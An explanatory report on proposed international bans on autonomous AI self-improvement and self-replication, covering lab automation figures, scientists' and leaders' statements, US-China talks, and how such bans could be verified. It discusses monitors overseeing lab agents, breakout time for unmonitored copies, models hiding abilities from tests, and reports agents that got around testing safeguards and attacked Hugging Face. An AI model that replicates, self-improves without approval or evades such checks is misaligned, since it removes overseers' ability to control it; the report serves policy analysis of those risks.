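# International red lines on autonomous AI self-improvement and whether they can be verified

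## What self-improvement is and what it means to verify a limit on it

In discussions of AI, a red line is a specific use, behaviour or capability that an international agreement would forbid outright. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have proposed several since 2024. One of them concerns autonomous self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or a successor more capable without human approval or help at the important steps. The proposals usually also cover systems that copy themselves.

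Some people fear that AI that builds better AI could outpace the people responsible for it. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made that case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he wants AI companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. A government that agreed to a limit would need a way to tell whether other governments were keeping it. How hard that is depends on what an AI system consists of and which of several different activities the rule forbids.

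### What an AI system consists of

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that are learned in training and stored as ordinary files. During training, the developer runs data through the model, measures how far each output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times across thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts finished weights to a narrower purpose, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, which doesn't change the weights.

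A model's weights only turn an input into an output. To have a model carry out a task, developers put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly until the task is finished. A model in a scaffold is called an agent. A better scaffold can make the same weights much more useful without further training.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

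Progress in AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power is the easiest of the three to count. Engineers measure the work done in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its capacity. Algorithms are the methods of training and running models, and a better one achieves the same ability with fewer FLOP. Data now includes practice tasks for reinforcement learning as well as text. A limit on computing power is much easier to police than a limit on algorithms, because chips are physical objects that need buildings and electricity, while an algorithmic idea can be sent in an email.

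### Three activities under one name

Red-line proposals, starting with the statement scientists signed in Beijing in 2024, tend to group copying and improving together. This grouping covers three activities that need different resources.

In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. It has to obtain its weights, find a machine with enough chips, install the software, start the copy and keep it running. This takes inference hardware but no training. The copy is no more capable than the original, so replication alone does not improve the system. It matters because copies are hard to switch off and more copies can do more work.

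*Self-modification.* A system might change its own weights or scaffold. An agent with access to its weights could write practice problems, grade its attempts and fine-tune itself on the successes. This takes training hardware, but far less than training a model from scratch. Rewriting a scaffold can require only editing some text files and running enough inference to test whether the edit helped.

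In *successor research*, the system does the work of an AI laboratory and produces a new and better model. This involves much more than writing code. Epoch AI breaks the work into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The run phase covers training runs and the upkeep of large clusters, so successor research usually needs a great deal of computing power. Reproducing someone else's published work is a smaller job, and models have become good at it. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives a model a paper's code and data and tests whether it can rerun everything and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

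Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-improvement that repeats, with each improved system doing the work that produces the next. Amodei applies the term to what AI companies already do and writes that it "is starting to happen" across the industry, while The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. A treaty banning RSI in Amodei's sense would prohibit routine work at Anthropic, whereas one using the stricter definition would prohibit nothing that any laboratory admits to doing.

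The two usages differ because a loop can repeat without being autonomous, as when a person approves every iteration. The red line forbids the loop that runs without a person, so a scale of how much human involvement remains is useful.

The scale that laboratories have adopted comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rates the automation of each from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is useful for looking things up. At 2 it "assists", speeding up parts of a task that a human directs and reviews throughout. At 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction while the human makes the decisions and combines the results. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it is autonomous and does the whole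 task with little or no human involvement.

The red line falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5, but the boundary is not sharp. A task would formally stay at level 4 whether its supervisor read every change or clicked "approve" without looking. Copying and self-modification raise a similar problem. An engineer who tells an agent to install a copy of its model on a new server is doing routine maintenance, but an agent that does so without anyone's authorisation has crossed the line, even though the computers involved might show nearly identical activity in both cases.

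### How far the laboratories had got by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of its own automation, using Epoch AI's scale, alongside its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude was at the "leads" level for 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and none was at level 5. So about two thirds of the work was at "collaborates", with a person still making the decisions.

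Anthropic built the index from its own work records, including Slack messages. Epoch AI calls the index's ratings "quite subjective" and says a task list drawn from human workflows would miss AI progress that happens in other ways. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too steep for loose scoring alone to explain, but the 26% figure itself is imprecise.

Machines also do part of the supervision at this scale. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's figures. About 30,000 agents do research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor screens every action before it takes effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human. Staff also watch the agents they direct, so human oversight extends beyond those 50 transcripts,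 but 50 is still a small number to describe as supervision.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced human a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary,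 and it used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded.

People are now the slowest part of the process at both companies. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the company's new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. A laboratory in a race therefore has a constant incentive to reduce human approval, which the red line would protect.

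All these figures come from the companies themselves. The closest thing to an outside check is a study by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, which published its results on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. On Anthropic's own benchmark index the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Employees had estimated in Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw no sign that a shortage of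 algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it had no confidence in that conclusion.

The doubling is less certain than it appeared in headlines. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning.

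Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic went further than its September figures and declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based that judgement on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a research programme.

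### What verification has to establish

Verification means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, arguing, according to The Next Web, that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. Anyone designing such a mechanism has to answer three questions.

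**Is the declared activity permitted?** Once a state has declared a laboratory or data centre by reporting it and opening it to checks, inspectors have to decide whether the work there stays within the rule. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access like that of an employee, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR's eleven weeks give some idea of what such access yields. The inspectors were competent and the host had invited them, but they still came away with a wide range of estimates and a heavily redacted report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going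 faster. The same concern would apply to any inspection, because inspectors need to see much the same information that competitors would like to steal.

The result of an inspection also depends on whether the limit applies to a model or to Anthropic's rate of progress. An inspector relying on the company's two November statements would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

**Is the declaration complete?** A laboratory can be honest about everything it shows while the forbidden work goes on in a covert project elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking the country's declared sites for years before searches after the 1991 Gulf War uncovered a large uranium enrichment programme that Baghdad had never declared. METR's assessment does not settle this question, and was not meant to, because it covered one company that wanted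 to be examined.

Work can also fall outside a rule without anyone hiding it. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed. A declaration that covered only Astra would have been accurate but would have missed nearly all of the increase on other models.

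**Would anyone notice a violation in time to respond?** Breakout time is how long a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage once it starts breaking the rules. A check is useful for prevention only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Faster progress shrinks the right-hand side. If the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic is about right, an inspector who visits once a year could now miss what used to be two years' worth of progress. The left-hand side includes the time governments take to settle the politics of responding to an ambiguous finding, which can be months.

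This inequality applies very differently to the three activities. Large-scale successor research ties up many chips for weeks or months, which leaves time to notice it. Self-modification through a scaffold may take only an afternoon on hardware that is already running, and outsiders can see little of it. Replication leaves the least room for late detection, because a copy that has reached unmonitored machines can make further copies, and learning about the first one a month later does not bring it back under control.

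## The international statements, from Beijing in 2024 to the United Nations in 2026

No international rule against autonomous AI self-improvement binds any government. Scientists, campaign groups and political leaders have issued statements, but none has legal force. Scientists wrote an explicit prohibition in 2024, campaigners listed it as one example on a web page in 2025, and the leaders who took up AI safety at the United Nations in September 2026 left it out.

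### The scientists' dialogues

Most later proposals borrow their wording from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI.

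IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for a ban on AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban applies to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers replication, self-modification and successor research. As written, a system that could improve itself without that approval and assistance would break the rule even if it never did so. Human approval alone would not be enough, because the statement also requires human assistance.

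The same statement has four other red lines, on seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deception. Under the deception line, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. A model that could do this could pass a test for self-improvement by hiding the ability.

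The scientists added a roadmap for enforcement that starts with national governments. They would immediately begin to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Each government would then know which advanced systems exist on its territory and have some means of stopping a dangerous one from spreading. Next, national regulators would adopt matching requirements. To encourage this, an international audit would compare each country's regulations with a global standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result.

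Developers, not regulators, would bear the burden of proof. They would have to demonstrate convincingly that their models would not cross the line, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody can currently produce such a proof for a large language model, so for now developers would have to rely almost entirely on tests.

Losing market access is a serious threat to a company that wants to sell abroad, but a much weaker one to a government that wants the forbidden research for itself. A covert project has nothing to export, and an audit of a country's laws would not find it. The threat also depends on who joins. If the United States and China both stayed out, the other countries would have to cut their own citizens off from the best models to punish anyone.

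The scientists could not commit any government to this. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release comes from the hosts and doesn't name the officials.

Many of the same people met again in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024 to work out how to enforce the Beijing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers back to the clause on self-improvement without restating it, and proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince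 the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further.

The thresholds improve on the Beijing version because regulators would start to look closely before a system was capable of crossing the red line. The participants admitted, though, that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". They also treated checking a company and checking another state as separate problems. They thought an international body could soon bring national AI safety authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports and contingency plans. They hoped research would later make it possible to verify what other states claim, including their declarations of large training runs, through independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into chips. They asked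 governments and philanthropists to set up international funds for that research. So in 2024 the scientists asking for the red line did not think the tools to verify it between states existed yet.

The dialogues' influence is hard to judge from outside. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, includes an insider's assessment from Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who helped convene the meeting. He said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies.

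The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025. Its participants again asked for specific and verifiable red lines, this time defined by behaviour, considering both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do. They also proposed a technically competent international body to standardise tests and disclosures. Like the Beijing and Venice statements, theirs was not legally binding.

### The Global Call and its deadline

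The campaign for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began in September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. It is run by two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They list many dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but don't name any red lines.

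The organisers left the list out on purpose, explaining in the campaign's online FAQ that they endorse no particular red line and that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. This helped them assemble a very broad coalition. By mid-2026 they counted more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Probably not all of them would have signed a ban on self-improvement, given how much of their own research OpenAI and Anthropic have since handed to AI agents.

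Among the FAQ's examples, the organisers suggest prohibiting the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", an idea they credit to Chinese and American scientists. This wording is looser than the Beijing clause because it excludes small improvements and requires a human only to authorise the work, not to take part in it. The second difference could determine whether a laboratory is breaking the rule when agents do most of a task and an engineer approves it.

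The organisers describe three levels of enforcement. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national governments would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance independently. They cite the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as evidence that rivals can reach such agreements.

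The demand is less precise than it looks. The French text asks for an "accord politique", a political agreement, which can be a joint declaration with no legal force. The English text has no such qualifier. In the FAQ, the organisers' hopes for the end of 2026 fall well short of the operational agreement with enforcement that the Call asks for. One possibility was a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations. The other was a joint ministerial statement in which a group of willing states launched negotiations on a binding treaty.

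The organisers had also planned intermediate steps. States were to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, was to end with a document summarising clear and verifiable red lines. The organisers' mid-2026 account of progress describes workshops in five countries, contact with diplomats from more than twenty, and expressions of support, but does not mention any government endorsing a red line. Workshop participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk. One was loss of control, which presumably includes self-improvement, but self-improvement was not listed separately.

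In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to the United Nations. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* describes a meeting that gave much of its attention to children's safety, deepfakes and access for developing countries.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

National leaders entered the discussion on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The statement refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July when they attacked the AI software platform Hugging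 Face.

They call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory" testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

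Neither self-improvement nor replication appears in the text. The closest passages are the leaders' statement that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and their warning that its development could outpace the ability to manage it. Testing before deployment would not fill this gap, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the work the red line covers could go on for months before anything was deployed.

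The language on verification is also cautious. Member states would "explore" an institution that would call a meeting after a threshold had been crossed, which is far short of a prohibition.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no UN agency and sets no technical thresholds. The meaning of "mandatory" is also unclear, since the leaders address that demand to companies without promising a law to bind them. Still, the call is the first text in the series from people who can instruct diplomats. It puts verification by an international institution on governments' agenda, which the scientists' statements could not do.

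Counts of the signatories vary. The list at launch has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and so did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, so the names represent 20 states and the Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
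- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total, though it wrongly calls Singapore the only Asian country involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries plus the Commission, probably because Finland has two signatures. By 24 September, campaigners were citing "more than 27" heads of state and government. The call remained open for endorsement, and if that figure is right, at least six leaders joined within three days.

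The countries that did not sign at launch matter more than the exact number that did. The Jakarta Post lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among them. Nearly all the laboratories that such an institution would have to inspect are in these countries, including Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris.

### The Statement on RSI

Three days after the leaders' call, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which welcomes the call and asks governments to go further. Its main demand is one the leaders had left out, a limit on recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Two of the three organisations also run the Global Call, so the same campaign has now chosen a red line, or something close to one. The proposed limit is a moratorium, whereas the Beijing scientists had proposed a standing rule about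 human approval and assistance.

The organisers object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" today. They want governments to base a common threshold on the companies' existing limits and have someone independent verify it. This is a practical starting point because the companies' thresholds are already written down. But Anthropic declared in November that it had reached its own threshold for AI-assisted research. If governments set the common limit at that level, at least one laboratory would have reached it before negotiations opened.

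The statement also proposes an independent authority with power to enforce the rules. The authority could require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally, which testing before deployment would miss. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings without the company's permission. Companies would have to report serious incidents publicly, and governments would prepare an international response that includes ways to shut systems down. The organisers don't define recursive self-improvement or describe how anyone would establish that it had become safe.

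By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. The Global Call had far more signatories, but it had been collecting signatures for a year, while the new statement had been open for four days.

The campaigners also had some support within the UN. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, had spoken in September in favour of limiting recursive self-improvement. The Statement on RSI describes this as a request to companies, while *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) describes it as a request that countries pressure them. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, adds that governments should invest in verification hardware to make a later agreement between the United States and China possible.

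### What Washington and Beijing have said

An agreement without the United States would leave out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said the United States would encourage the technology, not rein it in. He has also dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

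The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the speakers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Trump repeated the point on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

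Washington objects most consistently to an international authority with power over American companies. The Statement on RSI calls for something very close to that, and the institution in the leaders' call could grow into such an authority. The organisers of the Global Call list Vice President Vance among the politicians who have supported binding international guardrails, but the administration's statements since September don't show support for them.

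China speaks much more favourably of global rules, but it did not sign the leaders' call either. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping described AI development as a "symphony of international cooperation". He emphasises access, and has urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing nations build their abilities, and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A limit on self-improvement would fit awkwardly with a policy of spreading open weights. Xi also speaks of risk. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in which he told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Like the sentence in the leaders' call, this is too general to tell whether it includes a limit on self-improvement.

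Senior US and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described its contents on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

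A channel of this kind would be useful if an AI system in one country copied itself onto servers in the other. The government that noticed could warn the other within hours. The channel would not reveal a project that one side wants to hide, because each government decides what to report. Exchanging test methods may be more useful in the long run. If American and Chinese evaluators used the same tests for self-improvement, negotiators would at least have a shared way to describe what they wanted to forbid.

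Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first applies this to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations, which would be a much narrower promise. The agreement goes beyond a 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans should control decisions over nuclear weapons. Bessent didn't mention any way of checking compliance, and the agreement doesn't limit how either country develops AI.

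Press accounts of Shenzhen describe a meeting of the two presidents, not a working session of technical officials, so it is unclear whether the dialogue kept to its November timetable. The setting was unfavourable for inspections, because that same week the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thinks both sides may prefer to make progress on farm trade first because it is much easier than AI or chips.

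### Whether governments will meet the end-of-2026 deadline

Governments are not on course to meet the end-of-2026 deadline. As of 21 November 2026, they had not concluded an international agreement on AI red lines, let alone put one into operation with enforcement. Nor had they achieved the weaker outcomes that the Global Call's organisers had described. The leaders' call is a joint statement by a group of willing states, which was part of the organisers' plan, but it doesn't list prohibitions or open negotiations. The organisers seem to accept that the deadline will be missed, since in the Statement on RSI they ask governments to open negotiations "now", a year after asking them to finish by the end of 2026.

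Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly, compared with five four years earlier. Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight there, and ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports that he also called for responsible pacing of AI development. But the delegations want different things. Many developing countries are more worried about being left out than about self-improvement. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that they should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in writing. To attract universal membership, a verification body would have to offer these countries a role in running it and probably some of the benefits of AI.

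France might have been expected to lead, since it convened the Security Council meeting and holds the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies until 31 December. In February it named AI safety a priority for that presidency. At the General Assembly, President Macron called for the capacity to audit AI models instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". He also said that France intends to compete to build the most advanced ones.

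His main initiative this autumn was directed at companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported on 10 November that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. A reliable shutdown mechanism would help against unauthorised copying, provided the copies were still on machines the company controlled. But the companies' promises cover only their own products and give no state any assurance about another state.

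Of the examples in the Global Call's FAQ, autonomous weapons have come closest to formal talks. The Future of Life Institute, Brakel's organisation, reported in September that ministers and UN officials had urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument at a review conference in November. Self-improvement has no comparable forum. The largest summit left this year is the G20 in Miami in mid-December, where Trump, the host, expects to meet Xi for the fourth time this year.

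## Turning the wording into a rule that can be checked

Diplomats drafting a treaty ban on self-improvement could start from two short texts, the Beijing scientists' clause and the looser example in the Global Call's FAQ. Both are fine for a public statement, but an inspector deciding whether a particular laboratory had broken the rule would find nearly every phrase hard to apply.

### The Beijing clause, phrase by phrase

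The IDAIS wording requires "explicit human approval and assistance" before any AI system is "able to copy or improve itself", and it also covers successors "of similar or greater abilities".

"Able to" makes this a rule about ability, which depends on where the system runs. A model that writes excellent training code cannot improve itself if it has no access to its weights, no spare chips and no password for the cluster. If "able" describes the model alone, the inspector has to test its skills. If it also covers the model's surroundings, the inspector has to check the access controls, and a laboratory could comply by changing some permissions. The scientists wrote "AI system", which slightly favours the second reading. Under that reading, a compliant system stops complying once someone moves its weights to a machine with looser permissions.

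Taken literally, "copy" includes routine operations. Large AI companies run software that starts extra copies of a model when customer demand rises, and agents often hand part of a job to another instance of the same model. Nobody approves these copies one by one. A workable definition would probably cover only copies on computers that the operator has not assigned to the model.

The word "improve" doesn't specify what the system gets better at. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", so later generations could differ greatly from earlier ones. An inspector would need a fixed set of tests and a minimum gain that counts as improvement. The Beijing clause sets no minimum, so even a tweak that raised a score by a tenth of a percent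 would count.

"Explicit human approval and assistance" requires people both to approve and to help. "Explicit" presumably rules out approval inferred from silence or a general job description, but it doesn't settle whether one approval can cover a single run, a week or a whole project. "Assistance" has no lower limit, so pressing the start button might count. As models get better they need less help, so to comply, a developer would have to reserve some step for people even though the system could do it.

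The clause also doesn't specify which human has to approve. Approval could come from a thief running stolen weights or an official directing a secret state programme. A government could pursue successor research as fast as it liked and still comply, provided that people approved the work and did part of it. The clause addresses systems that escape human control but does very little about a race between governments, which worries many of the people who want a slowdown.

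Without the phrase "of similar or greater abilities", a laboratory could argue that a model that builds a separate, better model has not improved "itself". The Global Call's example covers systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation. It has no such phrase, so on a literal reading it misses successor research, the most important case. The organisers probably didn't intend this, since they credit the idea to the same scientists. "Significantly" qualifies only "improving", so the example excuses minor tweaks to a system but not minor acts of copying.

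### Five cases under the two wordings

The table shows the differences in particular cases, on the assumption that each system could repeat what it does with no more human involvement than the case describes.

| Case | Beijing clause | Global Call example |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes most of a laboratory's code and engineers review it | Allowed | Allowed |
| An engineer approves a training loop once and it runs all night | Forbidden, unless pressing start counts as assistance | Allowed |
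| An agent rewrites its own scaffold without being asked | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the gain is significant |
| A large model trains a smaller one | Allowed, unless the small model comes close to the large one | Allowed |
| A student's agent tunes a small model at the student's request | Forbidden if the agent runs on that model and the student does not help | Allowed |

The reviewed code is the easiest case, but only if the review is enforced. If any senior engineer can switch it off to save time, the system may be able to change itself without approval. An inspector would want to see that the laboratory's software rejects unreviewed changes from everyone.

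Suppose an engineer approves the overnight loop at 6 pm. The agent proposes a change to the training recipe, trains briefly, tests the result, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this forty times before morning. Her one approval covers all forty of the agent's decisions, which is enough under the Global Call's wording. The Beijing wording also requires human assistance, but if starting the job counts as assistance, this requirement adds nothing to approval.

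A rule that defines self-improvement as training would not cover the scaffold case, because the weights never change. An inspector would need the scaffold's version history and a way to test the agent before and after each edit to detect this kind of self-improvement.

Laboratories routinely train small models on answers written by larger ones. The small model is usually weaker overall, but it can match the larger one in a narrow field such as coding, so whether their abilities are "similar" depends on which tests the inspector picks.

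Neither text sets a minimum size, as the student's agent shows. If the agent runs on a commercial model and tunes a different, weaker one, nobody has broken either rule. If it tunes the model it runs on, the student has done on a small scale roughly what the Beijing clause forbids a laboratory to do. A treaty that made students offenders would be unenforceable and somewhat absurd, so any workable rule needs a lower limit.

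### Telling routine development from RSI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on this problem with an initial grant of $875,000. At the launch, the institute noted that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. The stated aims of its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* are to identify risk thresholds that people can act on and to work out how to monitor and escalate when systems can modify their own behaviour.

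Krystal Jackson, who directs its AI security research, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is useful because the same model can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. The five cases suggest which features of a configuration matter: who sets the goal, who decides whether to keep a change, whether the result feeds back into the system that produced it, and how long the system runs before a person looks. An inspector could check each of these without deciding whether a model is recursively self-improving.

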